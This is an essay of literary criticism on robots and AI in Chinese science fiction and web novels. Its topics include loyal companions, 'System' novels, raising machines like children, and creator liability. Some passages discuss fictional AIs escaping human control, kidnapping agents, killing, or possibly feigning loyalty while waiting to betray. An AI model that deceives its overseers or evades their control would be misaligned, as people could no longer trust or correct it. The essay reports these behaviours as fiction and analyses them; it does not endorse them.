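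Many authors publish a new chapter every day. Jiang Wei's thesis on such serials (2015) describes how early instalments are free, readers pay small sums for later ones, and their reactions reach the author quickly. Globalizing Danmei's *What are Chinese Web Novels?*, a guide from Grinnell College, links this payment model to the novels' pacing and cliffhangers. The workload can be very heavy. Zhu and An's *Infinite Scroll* follows an editor who left a publishing house for a "writing collective" and whose monthly word count rose from 50,000 to 200,000.

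A robot helper suits a writer with that sort of quota because it doesn't age and can explain the plot to the hero, which also helps readers who have forgotten earlier chapters. In a short story the butler can turn out to be a villain on the last page, but a web novelist who tries this loses a character whom readers have been paying to follow, perhaps for years. The publishing schedule may therefore be part of the reason machines in web novels are loyal, though this is an inference from how authors earn their money and doesn't prove that any of them reasons this way.

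The System helps the author with a different problem, deciding what happens next. When the hero finishes one task, it announces another, and no character needs a reason for it. Han Moyong's *The Database Form of Online Literature and Its Aesthetic Turn* (2026) describes popular web genres as a kind of database whose modules writers can recombine. A System is a convenient module because it can join almost any two settings. It also suits what Cold Window Newsletter's *The fractal madness of internet literature genres* calls the genre novel's "constant cycle of satisfaction and expectation".

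### Five kinds of robot

Bao and Chen sort the robots of online science fiction into five types. The examples here are theirs.

| Type | Example | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Mimic, which imitates people or animals | Old Cat in *Dead on Mars* (2018) | Does heavy labour and collects data on Mars |
| Companion | Wu Zhu in *Joy of Life* (2007) | Guards the hero, Fan Xian, and becomes like an older relative |
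| Military | The robot legion in *Earth Era* (2015) | Invades, and loses to human strategy |
| Assistant | Ye Luo in *Earth Era* | Navigates a voyage to Alpha Centauri |
| "Chaotic" machine civilisation | The digital virus in *The Great Cosmic Era* (2011) | Follows a logic of its own that people cannot read |

The types overlap because some describe what a machine resembles, others what job it does, and others how it gets on with people. Old Cat imitates an animal, but it also assists and jokes with the astronaut Tang Yue and rescues people in trouble, so it could go in three of the five rows. Ye Luo has no emotions, yet it keeps the explorer Wei Feng company in his old age. Father and Prototype, the guardians that confine whole species, appear under the same heading as Old Cat.

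Bao and Chen chose novels to illustrate an argument and did not count robots across the genre, so their article can't show whether loyal machines are more common than hostile ones. They call conflict between people and machines the mainstream of these novels, but they also write that Chinese science fiction seldom portrays wicked robot rebellions. Both statements could be true if the machines usually have a good reason to fight, but only a count could show whether they do.

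They also notice that companion robots tend to have feminine personalities. The masculine ones have a wider range of roles. Wu Zhu is a kung-fu bodyguard, and Chu Jungui, in another novel, begins as an experimental subject and becomes the independent hero. Two of the feminine ones come close to being the hero's girlfriend, so forty years after Lili asked for a divorce, these novels still seem to cast some feminine robots as romantic partners.

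### Recognising a master

In fantasy novels about "cultivation", where heroes train to become immortal, a spirit may live in an enchanted sword or ring. The new owner often binds the object with a drop of his blood. Chinese readers say the object "recognises a master" (*renzhu*), and from then on it serves him and resists thieves. Robots fit easily into this world. *Forty Millenniums of Cultivation* (2015) includes a creature that is part spirit beast and part drone, which Bao and Chen regard as an invention of Chinese web literature.

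A magical bond has an advantage over Asimov's rules, which a clever robot can reinterpret. In the story's world, a blood bond works like a law of physics, so the bound spirit can't find a loophole unless the author puts one there.

An engineer without magic has to rely on code, which works best when the machine isn't very intelligent. Bao and Chen explain that many fighting machines in these novels stay under human control because they never develop a complete intelligence. They obey in the same way as the robot dog Kaman.

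The other possibility is an agreement, and the one in *Civilisation* (2004) is unusually frank. A powerful artificial intelligence called the Advent tells a human leader that machine civilisation exists to keep evolving and to discover the truth about the universe. Machine civilisation can live in peace with species that don't obstruct it, and will destroy those that do. After a long struggle, the Advent decides that human civilisation has some merit, signs a peace treaty and leaves to wander the universe alone, taking the Earth with it.

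The treaty holds because the two sides no longer want the same things, though both presumably still want the Earth. It doesn't depend on loyalty, since the Advent has no master. That makes it easier to believe than a promise of eternal service, but it doesn't help people with a machine they need to keep.

### What holds Zhu Qizhen?

*Eternal World*, the novel in which the nanny Li Yun picks up a butcher's knife, also contains one of the most loyal robots in Bao and Chen's selection. Zhu Qizhen, a robot tutor who shares his name with a Ming emperor, has a full set of perceptions, emotions and character traits. He and the hero, Zhang Yunxi, look after each other through a series of dangers. When Zhu Qizhen sacrifices himself, Zhang sets out to do whatever it takes to repair him and tells his team that the robot is family.

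In Bao and Chen's account, affection and shared trouble hold the two together, and each has good reason to expect the other's help when it's needed. Li Yun, whose employer won't accept her as human, has no such reason. The novel seems to propose a bargain in which a machine with feelings will be loyal to people who take those feelings seriously.

The weakness of this method of control is that it depends on the owner's behaviour as much as the machine's. A company couldn't sell a robot with Zhu Qizhen's loyalty already installed, because that loyalty comes from what he and Zhang have been through, and a stranger who bought him would have to build it again from scratch.

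A machine can also be loyal in this way to someone who doesn't own it. In *Jianke* (2009), whose author also wrote *Joy of Life*, the central memory of the Federation's archives develops a feminine personality called Xiaofei, which secretly falls in love with the hero, Xu Le. Readers may find this charming, but the Federation has more cause for concern because the system that holds its archives is now attached to one of its citizens.

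*Qiannian huisu* (2019), whose title means roughly "a thousand years back", reverses the process. People rush the development of artificial intelligence to fight off an alien invasion, and a program called Lei awakens and escapes their control. The hero, Chen Feng, has to negotiate with it repeatedly. It eventually becomes Fanxing, an ally with an artificial body, a grasp of the logic beneath human emotion and a personality much like that of Chen Feng's girlfriend. Bao and Chen see a moral awakening in this. They may be right, but that personality would also be ideal for a hostile machine trying to get Chen Feng to lower his guard.

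In Bao and Chen's account, Zhu Qizhen's bond with Zhang never breaks. But his repair makes the friendship harder to verify, because whoever rebuilds a mind could also change it, and Zhang badly wants the old Zhu Qizhen back. If the repaired robot greets Zhang warmly, the friendship may have survived, or the repairer may have made the robot friendly to please Zhang.

### The System gives the orders

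In a System novel, the machine controls the person. The best-known forerunner of these novels is *Terror Infinity* (*Wuxian kongbu*), which Zhang Heng, writing as zhttty, serialised on Qidian from 2007 to 2009. He also wrote *The Great Cosmic Era*, which features a digital virus. The hero of *Terror Infinity* is Zheng Zha, an office worker tired of his repetitive life, whose name sounds like the Chinese word for "struggle". He enters a space controlled by an all-powerful "Prime God", which sends him through one horror film after another, including *A Nightmare on Elm Street* and *Jurassic Park*.

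The novel ran to 823 chapters, and so many writers imitated its formula that it gave its name to a genre, *wuxianliu* or "unlimited flow". Reactor's *Unlimited Flow* (2024), an essay for English-speaking readers, points to earlier works of this type from abroad, such as the Canadian film *Cube* (1997) and the Japanese comic *Gantz*, in which a black sphere forces dead schoolboys to carry out missions.

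Xiwen Hao's *The Research on the Writing Mechanism of Infinite Flow Novels* (2023) describes the terms that the System usually imposes on characters. The System makes the rules and posts the tasks, and the characters can't negotiate. They receive points, upgrades, superpowers or a card that saves them from death if they succeed. If they fail, they lose points or powers, face a crueller trial, or cease to exist.

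The System treats people much as characters in other stories treat robots. It gives them orders, rewards good performance and can shut any of them off. The hero studies the rules, finds loopholes, grows stronger and eventually breaks the System, as people fear a robot will do. Reactor describes the fantasy as succeeding so well inside the System that one gains enough power to remake it. Readers who would be alarmed by a machine that behaved this way side with the hero from the first chapter because the System never had any right to command him.

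The System partly undermines its own control. Xiwen Hao notes that even the hero's special abilities come from the Prime God's space. A System that wants people to pass harder tests has to make them more capable, and each reward makes the next order a little harder to enforce. Lili's husband makes the same mistake when he tells her to get an education.

Threats also have a limit. In *Hell App*, another novel Xiwen Hao discusses, the System requires the hero to draw a chalk door that would let ghosts out to harm the world. He kills himself instead, to protect the Earth. Many readers complained that this didn't fit a character the book had presented as a sociopath. But it is sound as reasoning about control, because the System could threaten him with nothing worse than death, and he no longer minded dying.

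Heroes who win don't always abolish the System. Some defeat the final enemy, while others, according to Xiwen Hao, take the enemy's place. The other players are then ruled by a man instead of a merciless program, but he has spent several hundred chapters learning to think like one. According to Reactor, the hero more often frees the other players.

It isn't always clear whether a System is a machine. The Prime God is called a god but works like an online game server. Xiwen Hao lists several possible powers behind the tests, including an artificial intelligence, a terrorist organisation and a more advanced civilisation that wants to know whether the Earth deserves to survive. Systems can also be fairly harmless. According to Reactor, they are often comic devices in novels that send a character into another world. In *The Scum Villain's Self-Saving System*, for example, a reader dies and wakes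 up as the most hated villain in a book he loved to complain about, according to Globalizing Danmei's summary.

*Mist [Unlimited]* (2020), by Wei Feng Ji Xu, is a clearer case of artificial intelligence getting out of control. An organisation called Tianqiong sends agents through time, and its AI guides their missions. A rogue version of that AI, which became conscious after leaving its original timeline, hijacks a group called Team Seven and drops them into a zombie apocalypse. A "time anchor" returns them to the same moment whenever they die, so they must repeat the episode until they find out what caused the outbreak. The agents must then complete more missions to get home.

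Nobody at Tianqiong can call the program back. Its human colleagues had trusted it to send them through time, so it already had the power to kidnap them by sending them somewhere else.

### Games, examinations and delivery work

The debt to video games is the easiest to demonstrate. *What's in a Game?* (Inwood, 2014) studied an earlier and more literal form, "Web-Game" fiction, which narrates players' experiences as they rise through the levels of online role-playing games. Unlimited flow fiction keeps the levels, but its characters cannot log out.

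*Terror Infinity* was less like a game than many of its successors. Xiwen Hao describes a lull after it, when readers left for fantasy, and then a revival through "data" novels that express the hero's abilities in exact numbers. Numbers help a serial writer show progress in every chapter. They also change how the hero experiences control, because a hero who can see that he needs forty more points may stop asking who is counting them.

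*Global Examination* (*Quanqiu gaokao*), by Mu Su Li, ran on the Jinjiang platform in 2018 and 2019, and Novellist lists 168 chapters. In the novel, people across the world have to sit a standardised test, and those who fail die. According to Reactor, the physics paper takes place in a hunting lodge with a Last Supper theme, the foreign-language paper in a haunted village and the history paper on a trading expedition stuck in the Arctic.

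The title refers to the *gaokao*, China's university entrance examination. Yuan (2026), who went to one of the best schools in his province, remembers a party official telling new pupils that their first day there was also their first day of preparing for the exam. For most Chinese students, the result alone decides admission. The exam is a good model for an author who wants readers to accept an all-powerful tester without explanation, because those readers have already obeyed one for years.

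In the novel, an examinee, You Huo, and an examiner, Qin Jiu, join forces against the System. Both have lost their memories. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, alarms go off and the System repeatedly collapses as those memories return, until the two men resolve to destroy it. Qin Jiu enforces the rules, but the System has taken his past too, so he has much less to lose by switching sides than an examiner who was doing well under it.

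*December 2024 Reading Paper (Part Two)*, a chapter of an online story from Jinjiang Literature City, features a humbler System. It calls a student in a library its "host", as if it were a parasite, and orders him to finish a past paper within six hours and get more than 60 per cent right. When he looks at the clock, two hours have already passed. The chapter prints the English passage, with Chinese glosses for the difficult words, so that the reader can revise alongside him. This System is as demanding as any in the genre, but its demands may benefit the student.

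The evidence for comparing Systems to workplace software is weaker, though the comparison is more tempting. *Xitong*, the Chinese word for "System", is also the ordinary word for a company's software. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published Lai Youxuan's report "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which spread very quickly online. It described couriers hurrying to meet an algorithm's deadlines and dreading bad reviews. Like the protagonists of System novels, the couriers receive tasks from a program they can't argue with, and they lose money if they are late.

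Zheng Zha met the Prime God in 2007, well before food-delivery apps employed millions of people, so delivery work can't explain where the form came from, though it may help explain why it lasted. An essay in Reactor interprets the endless missions as exaggerated versions of the daily struggle to make a living, and pictures commuters following them on their phones on the underground. It also finds an extreme form of late capitalism in *Survivorship Bias [Unlimited]* (2021–2022). Ni's *Ludonarratology and Gamevironments in Dialogue* (2024) argues that scholars should study gamification as a way of organising labour and governing people, but its main example is the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, not a web novel.

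The novelists may be the best link between the novels and platform work. A writer with a daily quota, a visible ranking and readers who can leave at any moment needs little imagination to invent a System. Qiu Xiaodan, in an article on the "platform, algorithm, capital" structure of online literature, argues that platforms' algorithms now affect the production of novels so deeply that they have created a new literary type. Wang and Wang think that scholars have been too gloomy about commercial pressure on writers, and quote Qidian's founder, Wu Wenhui, who dates the most prosperous phase of online literature from its commercialisation. Wu has an obvious interest in that view, but the size of the readership, more than half a billion people, gives it some support.

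### Who can tell whether the loyalty is real?

Readers know that Wu Zhu is loyal because the novel presents him that way and because they know what sort of novel it is. Fan Xian can only watch what his bodyguard does. A machine that means well and one that is waiting for a better opportunity to betray him would both protect him for now, and the second might protect him even more carefully.

Whether a machine has feelings doesn't determine whether it can be trusted. Ye Luo has none and is perfectly dependable, while Li Yun plainly has some and picks up a knife. A more useful test would be how a machine acts when it would gain from betrayal and nobody could punish it. Few heroes arrange such a test, perhaps because it is hard to like someone who sets traps for a friend.

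Sacrifice is much better evidence of loyalty. When Zhu Qizhen sacrifices himself, it is hard to see what a scheming robot could gain, unless he expects Zhang to repair him. But Zhang gets this proof only as he loses the robot, so an owner who waits for that much certainty will get it only once.

Magic avoids the question of loyalty by making disloyalty impossible. The owner still has to trust that the binding worked, because a spirit that had escaped it would have every reason to act as if it were still bound. Authors can tell the reader that the binding worked, but engineers have no such assurance about a real AI.

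System novels do without affection between hero and machine, but the heroes rely on the machine's honesty more than they seem to notice. Zheng Zha and his successors assume that the Prime God, though merciless, describes each task truthfully and gives the rewards it promises. If it lied about the rewards, they would have no reason to collect points and no loopholes to exploit, because a loophole is only useful against someone who keeps to the rules.

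In *Mist [Unlimited]*, the agents of Team Seven have to decide openly whether to trust a rogue AI. After learning its origin and goal, they don't destroy it, which Reactor considers unusual for the genre. They choose to believe that its central directive and its mysterious creator are well-intentioned. They found some of the evidence themselves, which is better than relying on the program's account, but they found it on missions the program had chosen for them.

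## Makers who must raise what they make

Team Seven meets its rogue AI after the program's character has formed, so the agents can only decide whether to trust it. A maker could start much earlier and raise a machine as parents raise a child, so that it wants to behave well before it is strong enough to do serious harm. Nobody would have to foresee every order or reach a switch in time if this worked. When the upbringing fails, the stories tend to blame whoever raised the machine or should have raised it. This is creator responsibility, the idea that makers answer for how their machines turn out.

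Raising a machine makes sense only if it can learn. At the 2020 seminar that the Berggruen Institute summarised, the researcher Sanfeng described how the field of AI had moved from symbolic methods to connectionist ones. Symbolic programs follow logical rules that people write, while connectionist programs are networks, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, that learn from data. Sanfeng thinks Chinese writers grasped this change quickly, and names Xia Jia, Hao Jingfang, Chen Qiufan and Mu Ming. The pioneering example, though, is an American work, Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people spend years bringing up digital creatures. A bad habit that a network has learned from a huge number of examples is much harder to locate than a bad rule, which an engineer can find and rewrite, so it matters more who taught the network and with what.

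### Zero finds parents for One

The fullest version of the idea comes from a web novelist who writes as Huishuohua de Zhouzi, "the talking pork knuckle". In the last chapter of *The First Order* (*Diyi xulie*, 2019), the AI Zero has complete power over human society and gives it up. According to Bao and Chen, Zero then copies all its data into a newborn AI called One, and entrusts One to the hero, Ren Xiaosu, and his wife, Yang Xiaojin, to raise. Zero hopes that One will live in peace with people and build a better system of ethics.

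The result appears in the sequel, *The Command of Night* (*Ye de mingming shu*, 2021), where the AI, One, has developed its own personality and become a "good AI" that evolves together with human beings. Bao and Chen describe a surprisingly ordinary upbringing, in which One gets two parents, an education and time to grow up among people. They mention no special rules or hidden off switch.

Bao and Chen write that human ethics has tamed One, but also that One is independent and has moved beyond a human-centred view of the world. These descriptions don't quite fit together, because a tamed animal does what its keepers want, while an independent adult may keep their parents' values or drop them. Ren and Yang would have to accept either choice.

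It is also hard to tell how much credit the couple deserve, because One may simply take after Zero. One begins life with everything Zero knew, and Zero had just given up power that apparently nobody could have taken from it, which is about the best evidence of good character a machine could offer. A second copy of One raised by a careless or cruel couple would help separate inheritance from upbringing, as studies of twins raised apart do for people, but Bao and Chen mention no such copy.

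Zero also makes the decision to have humans raise One. Ren and Yang do not defeat Zero and then re-educate it. Using their method on a real machine with that much power would require the machine to agree, and a machine that would agree is probably not the kind people need to worry about. The novel leaves open the harder question of how Zero became so reasonable.

The commercial pressure that favours loyal machines in other web novels may partly explain why the author lets the upbringing succeed, since a sequel in which Ren's adopted child enslaved humanity would have made Ren look like a fool. Bao and Chen prefer a cultural explanation. They connect the friendly machines of web fiction with a traditional ideal of treating neighbours kindly, and with confidence about technology in a country that is modernising fast.

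Hua Li suggests a political reason. She told Domino Theory that showcases like the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's New Year show, encourage Chinese writers to focus on positive stories about robots. The gala's best-known robot dance was in 2025, too late to have influenced *The Command of Night*, but the government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI. None of these explanations is evidence that raising a machine well would work in real life.

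### A destroyer who reforms and a murderer who does not

Lei, the wartime program in *Qiannian huisu* that later becomes the ally Fanxing, has no childhood like One's. Bao and Chen blame its escape on excessive development of AI and dependence on it, which bring civilisation close to extinction. The hero, Chen Feng, still manages to persuade Lei to stop being a destroyer, which suggests that a machine's character does not depend entirely on its early years.

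Chen Feng is less like a parent than like someone befriending a dangerous stranger. A parent is stronger than a small child and can take things away from it, whereas Chen Feng has to persuade something that could destroy him. Bao and Chen also read the change as people reconsidering their own emotional nature. In practical terms, it shows how risky a late education is, since Lei gets one only because humanity survives long enough to provide it.

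In *Mechanical Painted Skin* (*Jixie huapi*, 2020), a crime film that Huang Mingfen discusses, a robot becomes self-aware and hunts beautiful women, taking their skin to replace its own and hiding beside their boyfriends. It learns fast, loves beauty and wants to fit into society. It kills because it is obsessed with experiencing love, and nobody reforms it.

The film updates "Painted Skin", a famous ghost story by the early Qing writer Pu Songling. In Pu's tale, a scholar takes in a pretty runaway and ignores a priest's warning about her. She is a demon in a painted human skin, and she tears out his heart. Nobody made the demon or brought her up, so the scholar looks most foolish for letting her in. The film adds a maker, Dr Lin, which gives the audience someone else to blame.

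Huang holds Dr Lin responsible because Lin gave the robot life and developed the system that generates its skin, but never guided its growth properly. Huang quotes an old saying, *zi bu jiao, fu zhi guo* ("if a child goes untaught, the father is at fault"). In the slightly different wording of the *Three Character Classic*, a primer that Chinese children memorised for centuries, the father's fault is feeding a child without teaching it. That wording fits Dr Lin even better, since he supplied everything the robot's body needed.

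The robot's ambitions are fairly normal. Many people want to be attractive, fit in and fall in love, and the robot presumably learned from the people around it that beautiful women are loved. But it has no sense that the women are more than a supply of parts. Dr Lin might have corrected that if he had been paying attention, though society had already taught the robot a good deal, some of it true.

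Huang thinks the film also alludes to troubled relations between real parents and children. This is plausible, though it makes the robot sound younger than it is. The robot can plan a series of murders and live undetected with the victims' boyfriends, so it is more like an adult child, whom the saying about fathers does not excuse.

### When people do the betraying

In some stories, people turn on a machine that has done nothing wrong. In the short film *The Chef* (*Da chu*, 2019), people who have lost their jobs to machines take to the streets and beat a robot apprentice to death. Their anger is understandable but misdirected, because someone else hired the apprentice.

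In *Eternal World*, the refusal to accept the nanny Li Yun as human drives her to pick up the knife. That refusal is harder to defend here than it would be elsewhere, because the novel's virtual world contains living people, computer-generated characters and "memory people", all of them intelligent. Where the dead can carry on as memories, an employer who says that a nanny is obviously not a person is taking a side in an open dispute. Bao and Chen quote the scholar Hu Jiangfeng's remark that artificial intelligence also rebels because human values are confused. The household fits that description, since it trusts Li Yun with a family member's work without giving her a family member's standing.

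Machines in these stories don't always turn bad when people treat them badly. In A Que's *Living with a Robot*, a home robot called LW31 loses his young owner, Alice, after their aircraft breaks down. As *Science and Technology Daily* (2024) summarises the plot, LW31 meets the narrator, an innocent man escaping from prison on another planet. The two struggle back to Earth, where LW31 helps the narrator clear his name. LW31 then discovers that Alice already has a new robot. He moves in with the narrator rather than taking revenge on Alice or his replacement.

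LW31 introduces himself as a grade-A product with a 32-core processor. He falls in love with another robot, YFJ49, loses her, and plans to write a novel about it. The questions the newspaper finds in the story include whether robots should have human rights and whether LW31 deserves respect, though the second seems unkind to ask by the end.

An episode of the animated series *Yao-Chinese Folktales* also concerns a robot whose family has moved on. New Hanfu's *Yao-Chinese Folktales*, an essay on a culture website, describes how Wang Xiaoshun, a space refuse collector, crash-lands on the Moon and wants to die, but a rabbit-shaped robot keeps interrupting him. The robot served a family there, including a little girl it called "Princess", until they returned to Earth without it. The essay presents this as a story about human responsibility. The rabbit's good nature makes the family look worse,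 but it also weakens the theory that machines turn out as people treat them, since the rabbit and Li Yun both had owners who failed them and only Li Yun became dangerous.

One could reply that the rabbit's owners treated it kindly until they left, while Li Yun had no such early kindness. That may be right, but it is based on two characters whose authors needed different endings.

### Care in both directions

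At the Berggruen seminar, Xia Jia contrasted modern fictional AI with the robots in Karel Čapek's play, which exist to manufacture things. She thinks people now imagine machines that can communicate and understand because a society that has moved beyond factory work needs those abilities. In her own fiction, the owner also has to look after the machine.

In Xia Jia's *Goodnight, Melancholy* (2017; first published in Chinese in 2015), a toy rabbit called Lindy walks hesitantly across the narrator's floor. The narrator made Lindy, who has rough stitches, a scarlet cape and ears of different lengths. Nummi (2022), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, explains that the narrator is an academic with depression and that Lindy contains advanced AI and is there to help her. The rabbit comes from a picture the narrator drew as a child. She added it to keep a lonely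 boy company, then rubbed it out because she believed her teacher disliked it.

The narrator's therapist has advised her to treat the self she despises as a child she must learn to love. The narrator follows this advice when she holds Lindy's hands and tells her not to be afraid. She reflects that teaching the rabbit to trust her "is the same as trusting yourself". Lindy also needs sunlight, which sensors in her eyes measure, so the narrator has to take her out even when the narrator would rather stay at home.

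By most standards this narrator is a poor choice of parent. She is ill, and at one point she compares herself to a broken wind-up machine. Yet raising Lindy seems to be good for her, partly because it gives her duties she can manage. Nummi warns that people may come to depend on such companions and lose some of their social skills. That could happen, but Lindy works against it by getting her owner out to a park where there are other people.

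Hao Jingfang reverses the relationship in "The Question of Love" (2017), where a machine brings up its maker's children. In Wang's account, Lin An is the chief intelligence engineer of a technology company called Delphi. His wife has died, leaving him with a fourteen-year-old son, Shanshui, and a twelve-year-old daughter, Caomu. He brings home the company's latest product, a male AI housekeeper named Chen Da, and implants him with memories of the family.

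Chen Da keeps the house clean, serves meals on time, tutors the children for their exams and advises them on their futures. He updates himself at night. Learning faster gives him a sensation he calls "excitement", and each improvement makes him want more data for the next.

Chen Da offers Caomu much the same way of life. She is depressed because of academic pressure and afraid of disappointing her father. He tells her to block out her love for her family, which he regards as a primitive feeling from genes. He also trains her for an emotional test that people in this society must take before they can go to college, get a job, marry or have children.

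In Wang's reading, Lin An has found a new way to avoid the work that men like him used to leave to their wives. Because Chen Da is male, the home is now divided between people and machines rather than between men and women, but the man who receives the care is still in charge. Wang also argues that Chen Da's care is a form of production that turns children into efficient workers.

This is persuasive about Lin An, who is almost absent from his children's upbringing, but it may be slightly unfair to Chen Da. In a society where a girl with unusual feelings can't go to college, a loving human parent might also drill her for the test. Wang herself compares the story with "chicken baby" parenting, in which ambitious Chinese families push children through constant classes. Chen Da has absorbed his makers' rather poor values.

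The film *Zhuiji 8 yue 15* (2004) is an absurd example of a machine forming its maker. In Huang Mingfen's account, a robot travels back in time to make sure that her inventor's brother, a policeman, dies on 15 August. It seems that only grief will make the inventor, still a boy, work hard enough to become a great scientist and build her.

### Does the comparison with parents hold?

Fei Dao's question about what people should have taught MOSS was part of a more general argument he made at the seminar. He argued that an AI draws its principles and concepts from data that people supply, so people are in something like the position of parents and are responsible for choosing which values to teach. He was not especially hopeful about the result, and thought that living together and trusting each other could be extremely difficult if humans and machines ended up with very different values.

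The argument moves rather quickly from supplying data to choosing values. Parents supply most of what a small child hears, but they don't choose all of it, and children learn from overheard quarrels as well as from bedtime stories. The robot in *Mechanical Painted Skin* seems to have learned this way. A developer who trains a machine on the writing of millions of people is in a worse position than a parent, because nobody could read all of it first.

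Even deliberate teaching may fail. Chen Da is patient, well informed and always at home, yet Caomu keeps struggling with her feelings and Shanshui rebels to get his father's attention. Readers are glad that these lessons fail. But a child who can resist bad teaching can presumably resist good teaching too, and so could a machine with that much independence. Experiments on language models are a better test than a novel of whether good examples shape a machine's behaviour in situations its teachers did not foresee.

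A machine may also learn its lessons and then outgrow them. One such machine no longer puts human beings at the centre, which Bao and Chen count as moral progress. They may be right, since human-centred values cause much misery in these novels. But human beings might lose out when such a machine weighs their interests against those of others. Parents face a milder version of this risk, because their children grow up to be only about as powerful as they are and live among many other adults who can restrain them.

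Baoshu, another novelist at the seminar, thought that a truly powerful AI might need a radically different design from present systems, which mostly learn by imitating how people perceive things and make decisions. If its thinking were unrelated to the human mind, Fei Dao's comparison of makers to parents would be useless. Chen Qiufan answered Fei Dao differently, treating the subject as one more case of how people deal with those unlike them. He likened AI to a mirror that lets people see what their own viewpoint hides.

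Some stories feature a maker who is not fit to teach anyone. Fei Dao himself wrote a very funny one, *The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales*, which Nummi examines at length. An honest king builds an army of robots that are loyal to every king who follows him. His son, a compulsive liar, is tired of being known as the biggest liar in the kingdom, so he orders one of the robots to abandon the honesty it got from his father and become a bigger liar than he is.

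The robot travels to study with lunatics and liars. It falls into a black hole full of secrets and climbs out, but when it tries to discuss the secrets seriously, everyone assumes it is making them up. It is so determined to finish its task that it even escapes Death.

The old king taught the robot well, but his son undoes that teaching in one speech. The son succeeds because the king taught the robot both honesty and loyalty, and it chooses loyalty when the two conflict. The tale also makes it harder to assign responsibility to the creator, because a robot that outlasts its maker will have other owners, each of whom can go on teaching it.

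Bao and Chen quote Liu Yongmou's view that whether AI does good depends on whether people will work and make sacrifices to do good themselves. This is reasonable as a necessary condition, but not as a guarantee that good people will make good machines. Decent parents sometimes raise dreadful children. Love doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, as when Tu Hengyu endangers the Earth to give his digital daughter a full life.

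### Blame and liability

The saying that Huang Mingfen applies to Dr Lin is about moral blame, which readers can divide as they like. One might put most of it on Dr Lin, some on the robot and a little on a society obsessed with looks. A court must ask, more narrowly, what a particular person did, what he knew and what resulted. Neglecting a robot's education is not murder, and Dr Lin would be guilty of a serious crime only if he had known about the killings or should have foreseen them.

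Chinese law on compensation has a rule that resembles the proverb. Under the Civil Code, guardians are liable for harm that children in their care do to other people, though a guardian who has fulfilled their duties may owe less. But a robot is not legally a child, so the victims' families would more likely have to treat it as a defective product. Whether Dr Lin had been an attentive father would then hardly matter.

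Machines that learn do not fit this framework well. The Product Quality Law excuses a producer who can prove that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market. A company could argue that its robot behaved well when it left the factory and learned to steal skin in the customer's home. Creator responsibility would then pass, at least in part, to the buyer. If the robot has a mind of its own, it might share the moral blame, but it has no money to compensate anyone.

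Hao Jingfang's story shows how far legal guilt can differ from moral fault. Lin An falls into a coma after an apparent attack in his study. The public suspects Chen Da, the AI housekeeper, but Delphi, the company that sells it, accuses Lin An's son, Shanshui, of murder. When the judge, Qing Cheng, asks whether the charge is necessary, Delphi's representative replies that the company only wants the truth. There is no direct evidence. Chen Da uses statistics to testify that Shanshui is irrational, Shanshui reacts aggressively, and the court convicts him. Wang argues that Delphi needs a human culprit to prove that its housekeeper is safe to sell.

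Lin An eventually wakes up, and the reader learns that nobody hit him. A group of superintelligent systems, including distant descendants of Siri and Watson, had put his dead wife's picture on his computer screen, and he had a heart attack and fell. The systems disagree, and the story never makes clear which one was responsible. Wang takes this as proof that the controllable machine Delphi's business depends on never existed.

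A court would struggle to try such a case, because it would have to determine which system acted and whether that system knew what the picture would do. Lin An has broken no law, but he left his children to a machine, and Shanshui misbehaved to make him notice. That misbehaviour, which Chen Da compared with crime statistics, helped to convict the boy.

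## How far the Chinese stories differ from Western ones

Victor Frankenstein makes much the same mistake as Dr Lin. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), he brings a creature to life, runs away from it in horror and leaves it to educate itself. It later kills his family and friends. The Chinese saying about fathers and untaught children fits the novel almost perfectly, even though people often treat the book as the source of a Western fear of rebellious machines.

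A common claim is that machines rebel in Western stories and become partners in Chinese ones. *The Construction of the Robot in Language and Culture* (Cheng Lin, 2022) quotes a finer distinction by the German journalist Thomas Ramge, who said robots are seen as friends in Japan, colleagues in China, servants in America and enemies in Europe.

A single Chinese story about a murderous robot doesn't refute the claim that machines are usually friendly in Chinese fiction and hostile in Western fiction. But if machines in Western fiction are often friendly too, there is much less of a difference to explain.

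Bao and Chen draw the contrast more carefully. They describe Western robot fiction as wary and often pessimistic, and Chinese web fiction as optimistic about technology and interested in what people and machines owe each other. They think the difference was clearer in older science fiction and that web novels are bringing the two traditions closer together.

### Why the stories might differ

Religion is one proposed cause of the difference. Bao and Chen argue that theological ideas made Western writers alert to alienation, in which people lose control of what they have made. The underlying belief is that only God may create life. Big Think (2025) published an excerpt from the essay collection *Machine Decision Is Not Final* that quotes a nineteenth-century German critic who called early photography blasphemous because no machine could capture God's image. Asimov rejected this tradition. In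 a passage that Xiuqi Huang quotes, he insisted that his robots were the work of engineers, not "pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

King Mu, by contrast, seems to intend a compliment when he compares Yan Shi's skill with the Creator's. But religion explains less about later Western stories. In *2001* and *The Terminator* (1984), the mistake was to trust the computer with a secret mission or with nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks that building it was a sin.

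Philosophy may also explain the difference. Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else. Daoist teaching already includes many immortals, so an AI could be just one more kind of superior being. The *Book of Changes*, a classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, also treats change as normal.

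Song explains why some Chinese philosophers panic less about AI, but does not survey fiction. She also reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly could weaken family ties, and she finds human-centred thinking widespread in China today.

The ancient texts are divided as well. The Big Think excerpt notes that the *Zhuangzi*, a founding work of Daoism, warns against "clever machines", while the Mohists, a rival school, sided with craftsmen. According to *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to the same collection, stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds already caused fears of uncontrollable destruction in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). A tradition this varied could support almost any attitude to robots. It also changed very little between 1963 and 1982, so it doesn't easily explain why Chinese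 fiction went from Kaman, the contented robot dog, to Lili's divorce in those years.

Bao and Chen put more weight on history. China began to modernise late, and foreign invasions repeatedly interrupted the process. They think this left people less aware of how technology can go wrong and more hopeful that it would lift them out of poverty. Bourne describes a similar hope after Britain defeated China in the first Opium War in 1842, when some intellectuals wrote stories in which imaginary inventions let China beat the West.

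If this explanation is right, the optimism should fade as China catches up. The convergence Bao and Chen see in web novels fits that prediction. Lili's story is harder to reconcile with it, because she asked for her divorce when China was still very poor.

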